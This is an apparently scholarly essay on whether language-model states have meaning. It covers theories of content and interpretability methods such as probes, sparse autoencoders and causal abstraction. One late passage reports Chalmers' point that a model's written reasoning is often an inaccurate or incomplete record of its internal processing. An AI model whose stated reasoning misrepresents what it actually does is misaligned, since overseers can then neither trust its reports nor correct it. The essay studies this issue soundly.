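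The paper also has a version of the distant planet example, in which a community speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. The same text would plausibly produce the same model there, and the paper treats this as evidence that models respond only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility. The test seems to prove too much. If Rachel Carson had written *Silent Spring* in English*, a photocopier would have printed the same marks, yet the paper agrees that photocopies are meaningful. The copy would have inherited different meanings. It remains in dispute whether a model that composes new sentences preserves meaning as a copier does.

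If a language model's outputs are meaningless, their usefulness needs an explanation. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* proposes that readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker wrote them, which gives the outputs only "ersatz meaning". When Nadia asks which mammals can fly and the model mentions bats, she takes the word to mean the animals because that reading is relevant to her question. The relevant reading is usually also the one she can learn from.

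### Whether content depends on conscious experience

Causal and historical theories also face an objection from philosophers who think that intentionality begins with consciousness. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, for example, argued in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002) that an experience has content because of what it is like to have it. Someone who has the experience of seeing a red apple is thereby in a state that presents something red and round. They thought this applied to thinking as well. Hearing "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about relatives who visit feels different from hearing it as a remark about going to see them, although the sounds are the same.

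Horgan and Tienson asked readers to imagine a brain in a vat whose experiences exactly match an ordinary person's. It has never been in contact with apples or cities, yet many of its thoughts seem to have the same content as that person's, though most of the brain's are false. If so, those thoughts don't get their content from contact with the world. Horgan and Tienson allowed that thinking about a particular thing, such as Paris, also requires the right connection with it, but they considered the content that comes from experience more fundamental. On their view, if the model weren't conscious, S could meet all of Millikan's or Shea's conditions and still lack the kind of intentionality that Nadia's belief has.

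A defender of those theories can reject the intuition about the brain in the vat, just as Coelho Mollo and Millière deny content to a model that gets its weights by luck. Unconscious states are also a problem for Horgan and Tienson. Neuroscientists explain vision partly by cells that detect edges, and these explanations seem to attribute content to the cells' activity without assuming that it is conscious. Such cases are good evidence that science needs a notion of content that doesn't require experience, but weaker evidence that this content is the same kind that conscious beliefs have. If experience has its content by nature, with no further explanation, Horgan and Tienson's view doesn't meet Fodor's demand, although it might still be true.

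### Whether the theories presuppose representation

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the major theories explain what states represent in a system that already has representations, but not how a system comes to have any. Representations here are states that are directed at something, that the system uses in ways that depend on their content, and that can be wrong by a standard in the system's own organization. Wu thinks a theory is circular if it explains how such states arise by starting from a system already organized to have them.

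Wu faults several theories for presupposing representation. Fodor's account of thinking as computation starts with mental symbols. Dretske's learning period requires a system already organized so that a state can acquire the right function, and Shea's theory requires a suitable architecture. Natural selection itself doesn't presuppose representation, but Wu thinks that, in teleosemantics, it gives content only to states that other parts of the organism already use as guiding representations.

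A teleosemantic theory can avoid the circularity by describing use in causal terms rather than as "use as a representation". For example, a mutation in an ancestor of the toad might connect a cell in the eye to a muscle. The cell fires when something small and dark passes, the muscle contracts, and sometimes the animal eats. Nothing in this description involves content. If the connection spreads because it helps the animals that have it to eat, later firings of the cell have a function and can fail to perform it. According to the theory, representation begins this way, though not necessarily at a precise moment.

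Wu could answer that the toad's state is too simple, because nothing in the toad's organization registers a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Nadia can combine her belief about Paris with other beliefs and revise it, and simple teleosemantic theories explain little about how states like that arise. This would show that those theories are incomplete, but Wu's charge is that they are circular. A language model's later use of S is arithmetic, so we can describe it without assuming that S represents anything.

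## Where meaning enters interpretability methods

Whichever theory of content is right, we have to look inside a particular model to find out whether it has a state about Paris. Interpretability researchers do this and report, for example, that a model represents longitude or has a feature for coffee. They start from activations, which are unlabeled lists of numbers, so a person or another model must have supplied the word "longitude" or "coffee" at some step.

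Where meaning enters depends on the method. Researchers use probes to look for something they have already named, and sparse autoencoders to find recurring patterns that somebody names afterwards. In interventions, they change activations to see what happens to the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that work on probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of parameters.

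### Probes

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a label from another model's activations. A well-known example comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, who tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They collected the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", along with each place's latitude and longitude. They fed each name to the model and saved the activation for its last token at every layer. Then they fitted a linear probe to most of the places:

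minimize ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² over W

Each row of A is the activation for one place, and the same row of Y holds its coordinates. W contains the probe's weights. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize individual places. The researchers predict a new place's coordinates by multiplying its activation by W.

They scored the predictions on places they had held back, using

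R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average location scores 0. Probes scored 0.88 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 on the largest. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better, which suggests that most of the information is available in a simple form.

Meaning enters through Y, the coordinates. The activations and the fitting are only arithmetic, but the coordinates come from people who measured where places are. A person also chose to look for longitude rather than, say, rainfall, and put the activation for "Los Angeles" in the same row as the coordinates of Los Angeles.

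Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a model might not use information that a probe can extract. They also worried that the model might record only which country each place is in, and that the probe could then learn from its labels where the countries are. So they tested the probe on countries left out of its training, one at a time. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, with 0.5 as chance. For the smallest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had learned about location and that the probe had memorized how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones.

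### Reversing the longitudes

A simple check shows how much that conversion contributes. Suppose we replace every longitude in the data by its negative, so that 2.4° east becomes 2.4° west, and fit the probe again. To see what happens, imagine that each activation is a single number and that the probe multiplies it by one weight:

| City | Activation | Longitude | Prediction, weight 2.4 | Reversed longitude | Prediction, weight −2.4 |
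|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Lyon | 2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Marseille | 2 | 5.4 | 4.8 | −5.4 | −4.8 |

The only error is for Marseille, and its size is 0.6 in both cases. A slightly different weight would fit better, but whichever weight is best for the true longitudes, its negative is just as good for the reversed ones. The same is true of the full probe. If y is the column of longitudes and w the column of weights that predicts them, then

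‖−y − A(−w)‖² + λ‖−w‖² = ‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖².

Reversing the longitudes doesn't change how far they are from their average either, so R² is exactly the same.

The reversed data describe a mirror image of the Earth, on which Lyon is west of Paris. Llama-2's activations fit this mirror image as well as the real Earth, so we can't tell from the score whether a larger value along the probe's direction stands for a place further east or further west.

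−2.4° east is another way of writing 2.4° west, so the two probes have found the same arrangement of places. The people who wrote the labels decided which end of it to call east. The arrangement is still a real discovery, because a probe trained on longitudes shuffled at random among the places would fail on places it hadn't seen.

A newer method makes the human choice easier to see. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, rank texts by date without training a probe. They choose a few early texts and a few late ones, subtract the embeddings of one group from those of the other, and add up the differences to get a direction d. They then score every other text by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and d. They used this method on State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, among other texts,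 and recovered much of the chronological order. If they had swapped the early and late groups, d would have become −d and the ranking would have reversed, because nothing in the embeddings marks one end as the past.

### Maps and word associations

*More than Correlation* (2023) drew similar maps of places from two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) studied the smallest Llama-2 model again with Gurnee and Tegmark's data, but allowed the representations to be curved. It found curved representations of where places are in the mainland United States and of when songs, books and movies came out. A single straight "longitude direction" may therefore be too simple a description of the vehicle. The new method still needs coordinates and release dates to find the curves.

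*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports a more damaging result about what a high score shows. Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it, and represented each place by averaging the vectors of the words in its name. The probe reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, although no network had processed the names.

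Averaged word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which gave each place its own. These scored 0.79 for both latitude and longitude. On the same places, the smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.89 and 0.90. The median errors differed more, at 758 kilometers for Llama-2 and 2,448 kilometers for the article vectors.

Much of the information the probes recover is which country a place is in. Guessing the average position for each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the Llama-2 predictions correlated at only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every type of vector did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

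Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors resemble those of places further east or west. The vectors of eastern places were closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors of western places were closer to those of the names of American universities. A probe could learn a lot about longitude from associations like these.

The comparison shows that we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether a model has something like a map or a record of which words go together. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack models of the world, and the results come from fairly small and old models. Word associations can also reflect facts about places. British spellings appear near the names of eastern places because of where people live and how they write, so even a static vector carries some information about location.

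A probe may also pick up something other than what its label names. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this with an image classifier called ResNet50:

1. They trained a probe to tell images that contain, for example, a horse from images that don't.
2. They collected images without a horse that the probe had wrongly classified as containing one.
3. They trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from ordinary images without a horse.
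4. They tested the second probe on real images of horses.

The second probe had never received an example of a horse. Across 148 concepts, probes of this kind were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. Much of the ordinary horse probe's success therefore probably comes from things that tend to accompany horses. The researchers called it a horse probe because they had sorted the images by whether they contained a horse, but that doesn't guarantee that the probe responds to horses.

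### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is called a feature, and each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature contributes to the rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to lower the loss

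‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

The first part of the training loss measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activation. The second part is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the feature values and so favors using few features.

For example, suppose x is (3, 4) and every direction has length 1. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the decoder needs feature values of 3 and 4, so the penalty is 7λ. With the single direction (0.6, 0.8), it needs one feature value of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the penalty is 5λ. If activations often lie along (0.6, 0.8), training will tend to give that direction its own feature.

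This loss uses no labels. A researcher chooses the text that produces the activations, but the autoencoder receives only the activations. Renumbering the features and reordering the weights to match would not change the loss, so a feature's number, such as 9463, is arbitrary. Sparse autoencoders therefore come closer than probes to discovering formal properties without relying on meaning.

People choose how many features an autoencoder has, and this choice affects what counts as a single feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic. An autoencoder with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco. An autoencoder with 4 million features had two, and one with 34 million had eleven.

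Researchers name features after finding them, and they usually have a language model do it because there are too many for people to inspect. A program collects passages on which a feature is active, and the language model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. The model then uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

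Both the passages and the model that describes them contribute meaning at this step. The score can show that a description is bad, but two descriptions that lead to the same predictions get the same score. It would be hard to use the score to distinguish "coffee" from "words people use when they discuss coffee", although one is about a drink and the other is about language. A high score doesn't guarantee a good description either. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which automated descriptions scored well even on random structure.

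### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested how well descriptions of sparse autoencoder features fit the features themselves. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and an existing set of 32 autoencoders, one for each layer. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and OpenAI's o4-mini had written the descriptions.

Some features matched their labels. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. The researchers also tried steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. When they strengthened this one, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

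A feature in layer 29 had a similar description, "references to coffee". It was active on coffee, but also on the first part of "coffin". Suppressing it led the model to write about a "casket" instead of a "coffin" when given a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The feature evidently responds to the letters "coff". Similarly, a feature supposedly about Morocco responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel".

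This is the disjunction problem in a practical setting. If the feature represents coffee, firing on "coffin" is a mistake, but if it represents the letters "coff", it is not. Testing it only on passages about coffee could not have distinguished these readings. The result for "casket" is good evidence for the second, because suppressing the feature removed a word and left the topic unchanged. The error was in the feature's name rather than in the autoencoder, whose loss doesn't refer to coffee.

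The descriptions were also a poor guide to how features differ. More than 150 features across all the layers had descriptions that mentioned coffee. Three of these had identical descriptions but responded to different words and had different effects when strengthened. For five coffee-related features in layer 18, the researchers chose ten terms to fit each description, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés. The matching feature was the most active of the five for only two sets of terms. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" by itself. Another, described as being about climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

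Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and they also found features for sadness and for lists that worked as described, so we can't use their study to estimate how many names are wrong. We also can't always tell from it whether a description is wrong or the feature mixes several things together. But the study does show that a plausible name is weak evidence about what a feature does. Barez and colleagues list related problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain with different random starting values. If two runs produce different features, we need further reason to say that either set contains the model's own units.

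### Interventions and causal abstraction

Probes and feature descriptions show what activations correlate with. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change an activation and observe the effect. Ronge and colleagues did this when they suppressed the "coff" feature, and McCoy and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a network's vectors with ones built from roles and fillers.

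Causal abstraction makes this kind of test systematic. A researcher writes a simple algorithm that might explain how a network performs a task, and checks whether changing part of the network has the same effect as changing a variable in the algorithm. Suppose the task is to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". A possible algorithm has one internal variable, v, which records whether the giver was named first or second. It outputs the second name if v is "first" and the first name if v is "second".

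| Case | Names, in order | Value of v | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kristi gives | Juana, Kristi | second | Juana |
| Tom gives | Tom, Ana | first | Ana |
| Kristi gives, with v copied from Tom's case | Juana, Kristi | first | Kristi |

The researcher then tries the same swap in the network. The network may spread v over many numbers in the activation, so the researcher first applies a reversible function, called an alignment map, that is meant to gather v into a few positions. The researcher copies the values at those positions from the activation for the sentence about Tom into the one for the sentence about Kristi, reverses the map and lets the network finish. The algorithm's predicted output is now "Kristi". The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

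A person supplies meaning here by writing the algorithm and describing its variable. The algorithm's predictions are also what researchers use to train the alignment map. The score depends only on inputs, swaps and outputs, so it doesn't depend on what we call v. We could call it "color" and its values "red" and "blue", as long as "red" now leads to the second name and "blue" to the first. In general, if a one-to-one function g renames the values of v, and the algorithm's next step h is replaced by a step h′ such that

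h′(g(v)) = h(v),

then every swap has the same predicted output as before, and the accuracy cannot change.

This resembles the check with reversed longitudes, but the test still rules out many hypotheses. A variable that recorded whether the gift was a fruit would predict different outputs, and renaming it would not change those predictions. So a good score supports the claim that the network separates its inputs in a certain way and uses the distinction, but we supply the description of what is on each side.

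An intervention could also show us more than the place probe does alone. Suppose we changed the value along the probe's longitude direction while the model was answering a question about Lyon, and its answer switched from "east of Paris" to "west of Paris". We would then know how the model uses that direction, which we could not learn from the probe's score. But we would have connected the direction only with the words "east" and "west", and we would still need to explain how those words are connected with actual east and west.

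It also matters where researchers measure the effect. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied relations such as synonymy and antonymy, using word pairs labeled according to WordNet, a large database of English words. They trained probes to recognize the relations, identified the autoencoder features that mattered most to the probes, and added or removed those features. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reliably changed the probes' predictions. As they clearly state, they measured the change in the probes, not in the model's own output. The experiment therefore shows that certain features carry the evidence the probes rely on, but not that the model relies on those features to produce its output.

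### When the mapping does the work

The alignment map creates another difficulty. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is far too easy. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task:

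- the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as strings of text can;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answers.

Roughly, if every input leaves a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation and then rearrange the activations so that each swap produces the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting because the map uses complete information about the network.

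The experiments are more worrying than the theorem because they show that researchers can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the task of predicting who receives something, with language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complex nonlinear map, accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm still matched them to a large extent. In a different experiment, with a small network that compared pairs of inputs, accuracy for random weights was over 80%.

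This is Newman's objection again, applied to maps instead of relations. If any map is allowed, almost any network runs the algorithm we have in mind, so we learn something only after we restrict the maps.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but admit that they can't justify the preference formally and that some information in networks probably isn't linear. A more promising restriction is to require that the map work on new cases. When the team trained and tested the nonlinear map on different names, it failed. A map that had captured how the network tracks givers in general should have worked for new names too.

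Neither restriction relies on meaning, because we can say that a map is linear, or that it works on new names, without saying what any activation is about. So the result shows only that a high score means little unless we know which maps the researchers allowed and how they tested them, not that causal abstraction is arbitrary.

### Equivalent interpretations

Even with sensible restrictions, more than one algorithm may fit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Maxime Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can match many parts of a network and one part can match many algorithms. An interpretation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all the alternatives, or at least all those that differ in a way we care about.

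Sun and Toneva ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect how it performs the task. They then take two variants of one network and one variant of the other, and check whether the two from the same network are more alike. If that happens only about half the time, the networks probably share an interpretation.

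Sun and Toneva tried the method on a task with known answers, in which networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks that used different sorting algorithms still had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, that earlier research had found to predict the receiver of a gift in different ways.

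This method needs less human interpretation than the others because nobody has to describe an algorithm, though people still have to choose the task and find out which parts of each network matter for it. But it only compares networks. We can learn that two networks do the same thing without learning what either is doing, just as someone can match two sets of word vectors without knowing what any of the words refer to.

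Joshi and colleagues set out what researchers should have to show before they make stronger claims. They use three levels of causal question that come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** do certain activations predict whether the model refuses?
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
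- **Counterfactual:** for one particular harmful request that the model answered, which change would have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. An activation might predict refusal only because something earlier in the model affects both. Even if changing the activation makes refusals more common in the tested cases, other parts of the model might have the same effect, and the change might not work on new requests. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which changes they made, and which explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. They classify automated descriptions as evidence of association, because the descriptions only predict when a feature is active.

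They add that what we can identify depends on what we can vary. Two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if the sentiment of a text always changed with its topic, no analysis of the data could separate a model's response to one from its response to the other.

The same problem affects a state S that responds to "Paris". Researchers vary text in nearly every experiment on a language model. Barenholtz suggests using places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbors suggest. That could distinguish a response to described locations from a response to word associations, but not from a response to real locations, because the model receives only the description.

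Joshi and colleagues think that determining what a feature means requires counterfactual evidence. Some of this evidence is easy to get for a language model, because a researcher with the weights can rerun the same text with one activation changed. It is harder to know that the change affected only what the researcher meant to test. Even a complete list of what the model would output after every possible change would describe only how its states affect one another and its outputs, and our model and its double from the distant planet would have the same list.

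The table assumes that each method has worked as intended and has passed tests on new examples.

| Method | What it establishes about vehicles | What it establishes about use | What it establishes about content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A simple function of the activations predicts the labels | Nothing by itself | The activations carry information about whatever the labels record, or about something that goes with it; people supply the labels |
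| Sparse autoencoder | A few directions at a time are enough to rebuild each activation approximately | Nothing until someone changes a feature | Nothing, since the loss contains no labels |
| Automated description | When a feature is active | Nothing by itself | One description fits the feature's activity, though others may fit equally well |
| Intervention | Which parts of an activation make a difference | How the measured result changes in the tested cases | Some descriptions are wrong, as with "coffee" and "coff" |
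| Causal abstraction | Where the network could store a variable, given the maps allowed | Whether changing that part has the effects the algorithm predicts | Which distinctions the network draws among its inputs, but not what the variable stands for |
| Comparison of interpretations | Whether two networks' activations are alike across many variants | Whether the networks probably perform a task in the same way | Nothing, since nobody has to state the interpretation |

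## Whether interpretability can explain content without circularity

Every claim about content in the last section relied at some point on labels from people or from another model. Those labels already have meaning, so relying on them to explain why a model's states are about anything may be circular. Whether it is circular depends on what researchers use the labels for.

### Where semantic terms do harm

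Semantic terms can appear in three places when researchers study a state that may be about Paris:

- in finding the state, for example by collecting the activations that sentences about Paris produce;
- in the question, for example "Why does this state represent Paris?";
- in the explanation, for example "It represents Paris because it has the same meaning as the English word."

A naturalistic account of content is circular only if its explanation uses semantic terms. The question it answers has to use them, because it is about content. Researchers can also use them while searching for the explanation and then leave them out of it, just as chemists can describe H₂O without the word "water".

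In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan defends a similar distinction for neuroscience. A reader had objected that calling something in a frog a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, since one could describe the same processes chemically. The reader added that researchers decide which correlations matter based on what they want to explain. Egan agrees that researchers start with an ability they describe in intentional terms, but she denies that their explanation must therefore be intentional.

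Egan's reply is sound, but an explanation that isn't circular can still be wrong because its label matches a state only by accident. A researcher who tries enough labels on enough states will find such matches. Suppose 10,000 directions in a model have nothing to do with latitude, but each has a 1% chance of passing a test for it. About 100 will pass, and repeating the test on new places should leave about one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models produce more accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for these, many of the reported signs that models converge on shared representations disappeared, though some local agreement remained.

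A label could also decide what counts as a single state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems, and which level matters most depends on their purpose. The parts are still real, because whether a direction in a network affects the output doesn't depend on who picks it out. But if one way of dividing a network yields a state that represents Paris and another doesn't, an explanation has to give a reason for preferring one division. If the only reason is that it contains a Paris feature, the label is part of the explanation.

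### Deleting the labels

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a way to expose hidden assumptions about meaning. As *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts, he complained that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question. He recommended calling it G0034 and then trying to convince people that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that links HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program works as before but looks much less knowledgeable.

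We can apply the same test to an explanation of content by deleting the names researchers give the model's states and any word that attributes meaning to its states, inputs or outputs. We can keep the names of cities, because a naturalistic explanation may mention Paris as long as it doesn't assume that anything in the model refers to Paris.

Suppose again that a model stores 4.9 for Paris and 4.6 for Lyon, and that it subtracts the second from the first when Nadia asks whether Paris is north of Lyon. Researchers call the result, 0.3, NORTH-OF, and offer four claims to explain why it represents that Paris is north of Lyon:

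| Kind of claim | With labels | With the labels deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | NORTH-OF is 0.3 | G17 is 0.3 |
| Correlation | NORTH-OF is positive when the first city in the question is north of the second | G17 is positive for token 4512 followed by token 871, and for many other ordered pairs |
| Causal use | The model answers "yes", but answers "no" if researchers make NORTH-OF negative | Token 88 is likely, but token 91 is likely if researchers make G17 negative |
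| Training history | Training kept the subtraction because it led to true answers | Training kept the subtraction because it led to tokens that lowered the loss |

Nothing in the right-hand column identifies Paris as the content. The vehicle claim is compatible with any content or none, and the claim about causal use shows only that G17 affects the output.

The correlation claim implicitly relies on a semantic notion, reference. To find "the first city in the question", researchers matched token 4512 with Paris because the word "Paris" refers to Paris. We could instead use a causal history in which people who dealt with the city produced text containing the token. But if that history relies on what those people meant, the account explains the model's content by theirs. This account of the model isn't circular, but it doesn't meet Fodor's demand for an explanation in non-semantic terms, and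 it makes the model's content at least partly derived from theirs.

Now suppose the model was instead trained to steer delivery drones, and G17 is the number for the destination minus the number for the starting point. A drone flies north when G17 is positive and south when it is negative. When a package reaches the right city, a landing pad there emits a radio pulse, and a program strengthens the weights that led to the delivery. The weights that make G17 positive on flights from Lyon to Paris persisted because drones that flew north from Lyon reached Paris. This explanation mentions both cities and the direction between them, but it doesn't assume that anything in the model has meaning. It also distinguishes the model from a double on a distant planet, whose training involved other cities.

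We still need a theory of content, such as Shea's, to conclude from these facts that G17 represents that Paris is north of Lyon. The word "represents" appears in the theory only to state what the facts are sufficient for.

Even with such a theory, more than one content fits G17. It might be about the landing pad that sent the pulse rather than the city. It might be an instruction to fly north rather than a description of where Paris is. The history also fits both thinking of the place as Paris and thinking of it as the City of Light. Training with many pads across Paris would favor the city over any one pad. If G17 also affected the model's answers to questions, it would look more like a description than an instruction. These changes would narrow down the content but might still leave more than one candidate.

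Deleting labels doesn't catch every hidden assumption, because words such as "task" and "error" can bring in people's purposes without naming any state. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three ideas of representation, which depend on such words to different degrees:

- **Information:** a state represents whatever it statistically depends on. This leaves no room for error. Someone wearing glasses that flip the view may reach to the wrong side of a cup, but the person's visual states carry as much information as before.
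- **Usability:** a state carries information that is relevant to a task, or in a form that some later process could decode. An area of the brain that responds to faces, and sometimes to electrical outlets that look like faces, makes a mistake about outlets if its task is to find people. But researchers choose the task and the kind of decoder.
- **Use:** a state actually affects later processing or behavior. This may still leave the content open. Scientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives its snapping at prey, but they still disagree about what its activity represents.

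A naturalistic account that relies on tasks therefore has to explain what gives a system its task. In the drone example, training history might supply the task, as long as we don't say that the pulse counts as success because engineers wanted deliveries.

### Logging a model's beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes a much larger project he calls propositional interpretability. He wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would keep a running list of an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals. During a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

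A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A list of propositions wouldn't be enough either, because believing that a war has started is different from wanting one. To avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have. It might represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

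The log would be full of semantic terms, but they would only state what needs explaining. Chalmers takes the underlying problem from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked how to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. For an AI system, the corresponding theory T would have the form

T(algorithmic facts, environmental facts) = attitudes and their contents.

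The algorithmic facts include the system's structure, weights, activations and history. The theory would be circular only if it also needed contents as inputs.

Nobody has a complete theory of this kind. Chalmers expects the best theories to combine information (what a state correlates with) and use (what the state leads the system to do). Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has.

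Current methods can supply parts of a log without such a theory. In one study that Chalmers discusses, researchers located the activations that mattered most when the language model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they edited the relevant layer so that the model produced "Rome", it also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not changed a robust belief. Another team combined separate probes for names, countries and which name went with which country to recover whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

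Models that reason in words produce something closer to a ready-made log. Chalmers points out that this reasoning is often an inaccurate or incomplete record of what happens inside them. Even a perfect record would consist of sentences whose content we would still have to explain.

If content depends on a system's surroundings, a logging system needs facts about those surroundings too. Chalmers suggests including these facts where possible and otherwise logging only content that depends on internal states alone. Such a log might refer to "the clear liquid around here" instead of water. It would have the same entries for our language model and its double from the distant planet, so it wouldn't show which cities each model's states are about. He also thinks it is tricky to say whether the attitudes of a model trained to predict words are about the world or mainly about words.

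Chalmers hopes that AI will be a good testbed for theories of content. But to test a theory on a model, we would need an independent way to know what the model's states represent. We could first test theories on people and animals, since we have firmer views about what their states represent. We could then apply the successful theories to models, though a theory that worked for brains might still fail for models.

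### What looking inside can add

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that behavior alone can't show that a system responds to meaning. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to cues that people gave without realizing it. Grzankowski criticizes a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological research and found "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we can infer that the child is thinking, partly because we know that children's brains resemble adults'. We have no similar background knowledge about language models.

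Grzankowski wants evidence that a system uses a state because of what the state represents, but it is hard to see how meaning could have any effect. If a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word for love, the word's meaning plays no part in breaking the glass. Grzankowski borrows Dretske's answer, which distinguishes what triggers an event from why the system has the structure that makes the event possible. In a thermostat, a drop in temperature bends a metal strip and turns on the boiler, but the strip is connected to the boiler because an engineer chose it for how it responds to temperature. In a neural network, training could take the engineer's place, so the network's intentionality might not be derived from a designer.

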